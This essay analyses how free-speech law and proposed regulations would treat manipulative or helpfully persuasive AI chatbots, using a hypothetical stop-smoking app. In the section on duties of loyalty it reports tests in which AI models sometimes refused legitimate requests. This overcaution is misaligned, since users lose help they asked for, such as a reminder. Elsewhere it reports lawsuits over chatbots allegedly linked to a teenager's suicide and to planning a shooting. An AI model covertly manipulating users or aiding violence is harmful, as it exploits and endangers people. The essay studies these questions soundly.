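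*Commercial speech*, which mainly means speech that proposes a sale, has less protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government can ban it if it is misleading or promotes something illegal. Otherwise, a restriction must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. *Zauderer* (1985) set a more lenient test for laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts. An advertisement for the stop-smoking app is commercial speech. The app's messages about lung cancer probably are not, even if users pay for them, just as selling a health book does not make it an advertisement.

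American courts are particularly suspicious of paternalism. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. The state had defended the ban as protecting customers from poor service, but the Court preferred to assume that people will see their own best interests if they are well enough informed. This reasoning supports version 1 of the app well but gives little support to version 2, because its hidden images do not inform anybody.

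Some legal scholars would therefore allow more regulation of manipulation. Helen Norton's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, as quoted by Cheong (2024), describes manipulation as covertly influencing listeners' decisions "to the speakers' advantage". A law based on this definition might not cover an app that manipulated a smoker only for the smoker's benefit. Cheong's *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* proposes a broader definition that requires neither an intention to manipulate nor a benefit to the speaker, so it would also cover helpful manipulation.

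### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

These protections may not apply to a chatbot if its output is not speech. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after forming an attachment to a chatbot character. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims and compared its characters to those in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

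On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News. But she left the question open. The Free Speech Center notes that she was not prepared to call them speech "at this stage", and that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive them. The case has settled, according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, so no appeal court will review her decision.

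Defenders of free speech criticised the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and points out that courts have blocked similar claims against other media for decades. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, and that treating it otherwise would be worse because the government could then decide what AI may tell people.

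One objection is that nobody at the company wrote or even read the messages. The users' right to receive information largely avoids this objection, since a reader can value an explanation of nicotine withdrawal regardless of who or what produced it. But that right is a weak defence of hidden influence such as subliminal images, because users don't know about the images and might refuse them if asked.

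Courts are still considering the issue. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow is asking a federal court to reject OpenAI's free speech defence. She says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died.

In August 2026, a judge refused to block a California law on addictive social media feeds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports the judge's view that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests and not protected speech. A companion chatbot that produces whatever keeps each user talking might also be a mirror. A stop-smoking chatbot is harder to describe that way because it promotes its maker's view that people should quit. A company with a sincere message could therefore have a stronger free speech claim than one that seeks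 only engagement.

### Lawsuits against state laws

Technology companies have begun to challenge AI laws in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Minnesota law against apps that create fake nude images. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the judge asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was urgent. Techdirt has little sympathy for such apps but considers the law too broad.

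Cases about social media give a better idea of how a challenge to a companion chatbot law might go:

- **Health warnings.** A federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required platforms to tell minors about effects on their health, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports. NetChoice, the trade association behind that case, sued New York over similar warnings on 13 November 2026, according to Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*.
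- **Harmful design.** Another federal judge blocked an Arkansas ban on features that platforms know can have harmful effects. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) explains that the ban probably covered too much protected speech.

A notice that a chatbot is AI is easier to defend than a health warning because it states a simple fact that the company cannot seriously dispute. New York's ban on emotional appeals to minors is harder to defend because it depends on what the chatbot says. The state could argue that it is regulating product design, but Arkansas's law also regulated design. In 2011 the Supreme Court also struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

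New York's age checks may fare better. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. It also let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent on social media while a lawsuit continued. The Texas case differs, though, because minors have no right to buy pornography but do have a right to most ordinary conversation.

### A health ministry that persuades covertly

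Governments may persuade people too. A health department can campaign against smoking without giving tobacco companies equal time. But a government may not use its power to silence others. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that New York's insurance regulator had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its support for gun rights. The NRA said she had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but they may not coerce others into punishing or suppressing its speech.

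Suppose a health ministry offers a free chatbot for general questions and secretly instructs it to work arguments for vaccination into unrelated conversations. The ministry threatens nobody, so the rule in *Vullo* does not apply. EU consumer law probably doesn't apply either, because the ministry sells nothing and is not acting as a trader. The AI Act covers public authorities, but its ban on manipulation requires significant harm, and vaccination usually prevents harm.

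Data protection law would still require the ministry to treat people's personal data fairly. In the United States, Congress bars federal agencies from spending money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the White House drug policy office had broken this rule by distributing anti-drug videos that looked like independent news reports. The videos' good cause did not excuse hiding their source, although the Justice Department interpreted the rule more narrowly. An agency that put its name on the chatbot but hid the chatbot's instructions might comply with the rule.

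The European Convention binds the ministry directly. If the covert messages violated the inner freedom of thought, nothing could justify them. A court might prefer to assess them under Article 8, the right to private life, which protects psychological integrity and allows interference that is necessary to protect health. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court accepted fines for parents who refused compulsory vaccinations for their children.

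An open fine may be easier to defend than a secret attempt to persuade. The Czech parents knew the law and could challenge it, but people cannot foresee or contest influence that the ministry hides from them, and Article 8 requires interference to have a clear legal basis. The ministry would also have to explain why an openly persuasive chatbot would not be enough. That would be difficult, because Velez and colleagues found open argument far more effective than covert argument on a political topic.

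Kavoliūnaitė-Ragauskienė (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Manipulation*, would restrict manipulation only if it harms individuals or the public. That standard might allow the ministry's chatbot, but it leaves out a harm particular to governments. Voters can't hold a ministry responsible for a campaign they don't know about, and the next minister could use the same chatbot to defend the government's record.

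### When the two rights conflict

A broad right against manipulation would restrict much legitimate speech. Under Greece's proselytism law, which has a reasonable-sounding ban on exploiting trust, need and naivety, police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992 and courts convicted 208 of them, according to figures that the government did not dispute in *Kokkinakis*. A vague ban on manipulative AI could likewise give officials a reason to investigate chatbots whose opinions they dislike.

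If a broad right to free speech protected every chatbot reply as strongly as a political pamphlet, a state would struggle to stop a company from using a lonely teenager's secrets to keep him talking. Legislators could require companies to disclose when a chatbot is trying to persuade someone, but people can often be persuaded even when they recognise the attempt.

European courts can weigh the two interests against each other, because the European Convention on Human Rights lets states limit freedom of expression to protect health and other people's rights. American courts rely more on categories, so the outcome depends largely on whether they classify a chatbot's reply as speech, advertising or part of a product's design.

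The conflict is smallest for hidden images. The usual reasons for protecting speech are that listeners can judge it and opponents can answer it, which they cannot do if they don't know the message is there. A ban on the technique would also not favour one opinion over another, because it would apply whether the images discouraged smoking or promoted it. A character that expresses disappointment is much harder to regulate. "I was sad that you smoked today" may be an honest appeal to a user who enjoys the character but heavy pressure on one who depends on it, and a law against the sentence would cover both cases.

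## Proposed regulatory tools and how they treat helpful influence

Legislators could give people new rights, impose duties on AI companies, or regulate how companies build and test their systems, rather than ban particular sentences. Scholars, policy researchers and developers have proposed at least seven such tools. Most respond to harmful manipulation, and their effect on a system that helps its users often depends on details the proposals mention only briefly.

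### A right not to be manipulated

*The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) supports a moral right against manipulation but is more cautious about a legal one, which could easily be too vague or too broad. Sunstein would begin by banning the worst practices. He considers some manipulators thieves, such as those who use hidden terms or automatic enrolment to take people's money and time.

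In the 2025 podcast interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler), Sunstein compared this right to the right to privacy, which was fairly new around 1900 and became more specific over time. He said that someone who unknowingly signed up for monthly payments, for example, should be able to get out of the contract. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, objected that this sounded like fraud, which is already illegal. Sunstein replied that there may be no fraud if the term is in the contract but hard to find. Consumer law already covers much of this conduct, so the right would add most if it let individuals sue, which the FTC Act does not.

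A right not to be manipulated would not cover most helpful influence if it were based on theft. For example, version 2 of the stop-smoking app, with its hidden images, takes no money from someone who downloads it for free. But Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, also bases a moral right on autonomy and dignity. A legal right with that basis would cover the hidden images even if every user quit smoking.

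### Duties of loyalty

The law requires a *fiduciary*, such as a lawyer or trustee, to put another person's interests first. More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries". Marks observes that the idea shaped academic debate but never took hold in law. In 2021 Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a similar duty for privacy law. It would bar companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust them.

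Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, apply the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel. The companies that develop and deploy an agent would owe the duty, since software has no assets with which to pay compensation. They would have four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. Prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners against the users' interests.
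3. Use the data only for the user's task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

Under a duty that applies when an agent acts on someone's behalf, a stop-smoking app that ordered nicotine patches for its users could not choose a partner's brand at twice the usual price. The duty might not cover an app that only sends messages. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, proposes a duty of care for systems that people use for emotional support, whatever the companies call them, which would cover more of these apps. He would also ban guilt-inducing replies to users who try to leave, and he mentions no exception for a reply that keeps a smoker talking until a craving passes.

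Any duty to serve the user's interests requires a way to decide what those interests are. Suppose a man wants to give up his daily cigarettes but still smoke a cigar at weddings. An app designed to serve his goals would help him do that, while one designed to serve his health would press him to give up the cigar too. Genasci Smith and colleagues limit the duty to the task the user has delegated, which favours his own goal. That suits an adult who has thought about what he wants, but it doesn't settle what the app should do if he changes his mind late one night.

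Loyalty doesn't rule out secrecy either. A loyal company could hide its images with the same good intentions as the obstetrician in *Montgomery* who kept quiet about a risk, so a duty for AI companies would also need to require informed consent, as medicine does.

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from practices that loyalty to users would forbid. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that healthcare and finance already manage such conflicts, and that duties to patients and clients sometimes override duties to shareholders. They would start with those two sectors.

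They do not expect private lawsuits to be enough, because users rarely see that an agent has steered them and each user loses little. They would also require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, would require agent providers to register with the FTC and would forbid agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment. Influence that benefits both provider and user would not violate that rule.

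Companies are unlikely to accept such duties voluntarily. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) finds that commercial AI providers generally do not agree in their consumer terms to act as fiduciaries. Tests by the same Stanford project, Loyal Agents, suggest that the technology is less of an obstacle. In 47 scenarios, AI models followed clear rules, such as a ban on kickbacks, almost perfectly when they had been told their duties. However, they sometimes refused legitimate requests, and a health app with this problem might withhold a reminder the user had asked for.

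### Disclosure of a persuasive aim

EU law requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. A stronger rule would require them to say what the machine is meant to get people to do and who benefits. The stop-smoking app might open with "This app is designed to get you to stop smoking. An insurer pays us for every user who quits."

In *Reaching the last mile*, a study of chatbot design for people recovering from a stroke, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) show how a company could do this message by message. Unlike "Based on your rehab plan, it's time for your daily hand exercises", the message "You should do your exercises now" doesn't explain the suggestion, and they classify it as manipulation. That seems harsh for a blunt reminder, but the message with the explanation is clearly better.

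Disclosure could weaken influence that helps people, though it doesn't always. In a 2015 experiment, George Loewenstein and colleagues told people about the default options in a hypothetical document on end-of-life care, and the defaults still affected their choices. The DISARM interface greatly reduced a chatbot's influence, but that chatbot had a harmful aim. Smith and colleagues also found that DISARM's disclosures made people see the chatbot as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned. A smoker who received similar warnings about every emotional appeal might come to distrust good advice, so for helpful systems, a neutral statement of the aim is safer than a warning.

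The format matters too. Before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of DISARM. The participants engaged with short tags attached to messages but rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic used so far, and some found the panel overwhelming.

Genasci Smith and colleagues object that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. This is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but a stated aim gives regulators a claim to check. If a company tells users that its app only helps them quit, and investigators find instructions to sell subscriptions when users are vulnerable, they can bring a deception case without defining manipulation.

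### A register of therapeutic systems

*The therapeutic caveat*, an OECD.AI post, proposed conditions for using the European Parliament's abandoned exemption for therapy. A company would submit a statement of the persuasive or manipulative methods in its system, explain why the therapy needs them, and provide supporting evidence. A public portal would list the approved systems.

This is the most permissive of the seven tools towards covert help, since a company could lawfully use hidden images if it proved that they worked. *The therapeutic caveat* warns that companies might apply the word "therapeutic" too broadly, citing brain-training apps that keep users coming back although the evidence of benefit is mixed. It also warns that companies could certify their own products by claiming that they belong in the lowest class of medical device, although it says such systems are very unlikely to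 qualify.

Outside review would address much of this concern. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that EU manufacturers need clinical evidence, a quality management system and approval from an independent reviewer, called a *notified body*, for products in the second-lowest class and above. They cite research from September 2024 on 1,055 customised health chatbots, which found that 59% presented themselves as medical experts but none had approval from EU, US or Australian regulators.

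A company can avoid these rules by changing what it says the product is for. For example, a wooden stick is a food accessory if it holds an ice lolly, but a medical device if a doctor uses it to hold down a patient's tongue. The company behind version 2 might call it a wellbeing app. The company would have a reason to register only if covert techniques were otherwise illegal, and the AI Act does not ban them when they are harmless. The register would therefore need to be paired with a stricter ban on covert techniques.

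### Testing and audits

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for companies that build the most capable AI models and choose to sign the EU's voluntary code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation; cyberattacks; loss of control; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and assess it again.

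The code mainly addresses influence over large populations or important decision-makers, including influence that builds up over a long conversation and that people cannot detect. Goutbeek wants the code to state clearly that a model's influence on its own users counts. He also points out that its obligations apply only to models above a computing-power threshold, although older and weaker models also inspired intense attachment. A stop-smoking app built on a small model could therefore fall outside these obligations.

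Developers' own policies on manipulation differ. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks and left the problem to its rules on how people may use its models and how the models should behave. Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant.

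Google DeepMind's threshold is based on harm, so a model could covertly help smokers without reaching it. Anthropic's rule would count against using hidden images to do this, even if they worked, because the rule is based on the method of influence.

Tests of persuasive ability also do not reliably distinguish help from harm, because the model best at getting people to quit smoking may also be best at selling them cigarettes. It helps to measure a model's methods separately from its results, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Their findings varied by country, so a model that passes in one country may need another test elsewhere. They also could not ethically cause participants serious harm, so regulators have to infer the worst effects from minor ones.

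Goutbeek proposes an independent testing body for companion chatbots, modelled on Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. The body could check whether a chatbot makes users feel guilty for leaving, or whether its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but when the Rover 100 received one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Ratings would allow helpful emotional appeals while showing buyers which products use them.

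California's 2026 audit law concerns risks to children. Auditors who look only for risks could mark down a chatbot for showing affection to a teenager with epilepsy and miss that she now takes her tablets. A fair audit of a health product would record both the risk and the benefit.

### Limits on data about human weaknesses

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany proposes a law banning developers from training AI models on research in neuroscience and behavioural economics, including work on loss aversion, anchoring and how choices are framed. Developers would document how they complied and submit random samples of their training data for inspection. Governments could try to extract the banned knowledge from finished models, and pay outside hackers who succeeded.

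Skladany accepts that a model might work out human weaknesses from ordinary text, but thinks this doesn't excuse companies from acting now. That reply understates the difficulty, because novels, advertisements and sales scripts are full of manipulation, and a model can learn from them without training on psychology journals. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also suggest that much of AI's persuasive advantage comes from producing large amounts of information quickly, which the ban wouldn't affect.

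The ban would make helpful systems much less useful. A model without information about framing could not warn a patient that a survival rate and a death rate can describe the same risk. A model without information about rewards and habits would be poor at helping people stop smoking. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and public health research, and for specialised educational tools if developers isolate them from other AI programs and the internet. A consumer health app might not qualify for either exception.

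Limits on how companies use personal data are more precise. Under the third obligation that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose, an app could use data on when a smoker relapses to send him support when he needs it, but would need his informed consent before using that data for advertising. The company would break the rule even if the user came to no harm, just as a lawyer breaches a duty by trading shares on a client's secrets even if the client loses nothing.

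### Goals that users set

The last approach lets users decide what a system should influence them to do. No single proposal contains all its parts, but Laukkonen and colleagues' idea of "consented guidance" comes close. Users would choose a goal and opt in to particular methods. They could also view a log of how the system had tried to influence them, and leave easily. Marsfeldt and colleagues contrast "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" with an order to walk 10,000 steps, a target the patient never chose.

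This approach suits helpful influence well because a smoker can ask for heavy pressure without exposing anyone else to it. Its main weakness is that a system could talk users into a goal. As with advance consent, companies should ask users for their goal before the persuasion begins, and the log should record any later change of goal and the messages that came before it.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe a paradox in keeping logs. Investigators need detailed records to trace a medical system's mistakes, but those records may contain intimate information about patients. An insurer or an estranged spouse, for example, would be interested in a list of someone's relapses and lonely evenings. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered records, with different levels of access for different people, and rules that separate routine data from evidence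 a regulator may need. An app could store full conversations on the user's phone and send the company only the type and time of each technique it uses.

Users who are attached to a character need more than a cancel button to leave easily. After OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users who had bonded with it protested, and the company restored it within days. Goutbeek would require companies to let users take their data to another service and to plan for when a companion is discontinued. A smoker could then leave version 5 and keep the record of what had helped.

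### One app under three proposals

The tools act on different things, which explains why they would treat the same hidden images so differently.

| Tool | Acts mainly on | Effect on hidden images that help smokers quit |
|---|---|---|
| Right not to be manipulated | Method; in the narrow version, also harm | Banned by a broad right, probably allowed by a narrow one |
| Duty of loyalty | Relationship | Allowed if they serve the user's interests, unless the duty includes full disclosure |
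| Disclosure of the aim | Method | Allowed if the company states the aim, unless it must also reveal the technique |
| Therapeutic register | Intention and harm | Allowed with a stated purpose and good evidence |
| Testing and audits | Harm, and sometimes method | Allowed if tests find no serious risk |
| Data limits | Method | Images that are the same for everyone largely unaffected |
| User-set goals | Relationship and method | Allowed only if the user opts in to them |

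Suppose a company tests version 2 on 2,000 smokers. Half watch videos with the hidden images and half watch the same videos without them. A year later, 18% of the first group have quit, compared with 10% of the second, and nobody has had serious side effects. The company releases the app without mentioning the images. When it later tells users about them, nine in ten approve.

Under a broad right against manipulation, the trial would be irrelevant. The company would have violated the right when it showed the first image, so users who object could sue even if they had quit. Their financial loss might be close to nothing, so the right would have little practical effect unless the law set minimum damages. Under the narrow right, they would need to show that the company had taken their money or time, for example by charging for an app they would have refused had they known about the images.

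Under a duty of loyalty, the results would help the company show that it had served its users' interests. But fiduciaries normally have to disclose important facts, and the company's use of hidden images is surely one. The users' approval matters more here than under the other two tools, because people can usually excuse a fiduciary's breach once they know all the facts, but they can do so only for themselves, so the nine who approve cannot excuse it for the tenth.

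The register would give most weight to the trial. Medical trials normally require informed consent, so the participants would have known that their videos might contain hidden images. If the images still worked, the company has no evidence for its claim that they must be kept secret from customers. The regulator could approve the images on condition that the company tells users what the participants were told.

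### Combining the tools and paying for them

Several tools work better together. A company could let users set their goals, state its own aim, and register any technique that users will not notice. A duty of loyalty would then deal with commercial conflicts of interest, such as a payment from a maker of nicotine patches. The developer of the underlying model should do most of the testing because it can better afford large experiments, but the app company still has to test what its own instructions make the model do.

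Other combinations of tools conflict. Detailed logs help auditors but leave companies holding more sensitive data. A broad right to sue over manipulation would undermine the register unless approval protected companies from such claims.

A small developer can state an aim and ask about goals with little more than a few screens of text. Clinical evidence and outside review cost far more. Marsfeldt and colleagues note that staying a wellbeing app saves time and money, but the developer must then avoid medical claims and may find it harder to reach patients through hospitals. A cheaper design is a chatbot that follows fixed rules and sends only messages people wrote in advance. Reviewers can check every message, and a purely rule-based chatbot falls outside the AI Act, but it would be less flexible in conversation.

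Public health bodies have no shareholders, so a duty of loyalty would rarely conflict with their other obligations. They may still lack the money for a trial, so a register could help if it let a health service reuse a technique that another body had already tested, without proving it again for each app. A right to sue would be a greater risk for a free app run by a charity, since even a weak claim could cost more to defend than the charity spends on the app.

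Research rules can also make it harder to learn whether chatbots help patients. Goutbeek points out that scientists who want to study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients must treat it as a medical device, although the same patients can already use commercial chatbots freely. He proposes letting academics and clinicians study such systems without triggering the device rules. Without such a change, a small clinic might find it easier to recommend an untested chatbot than to test it.
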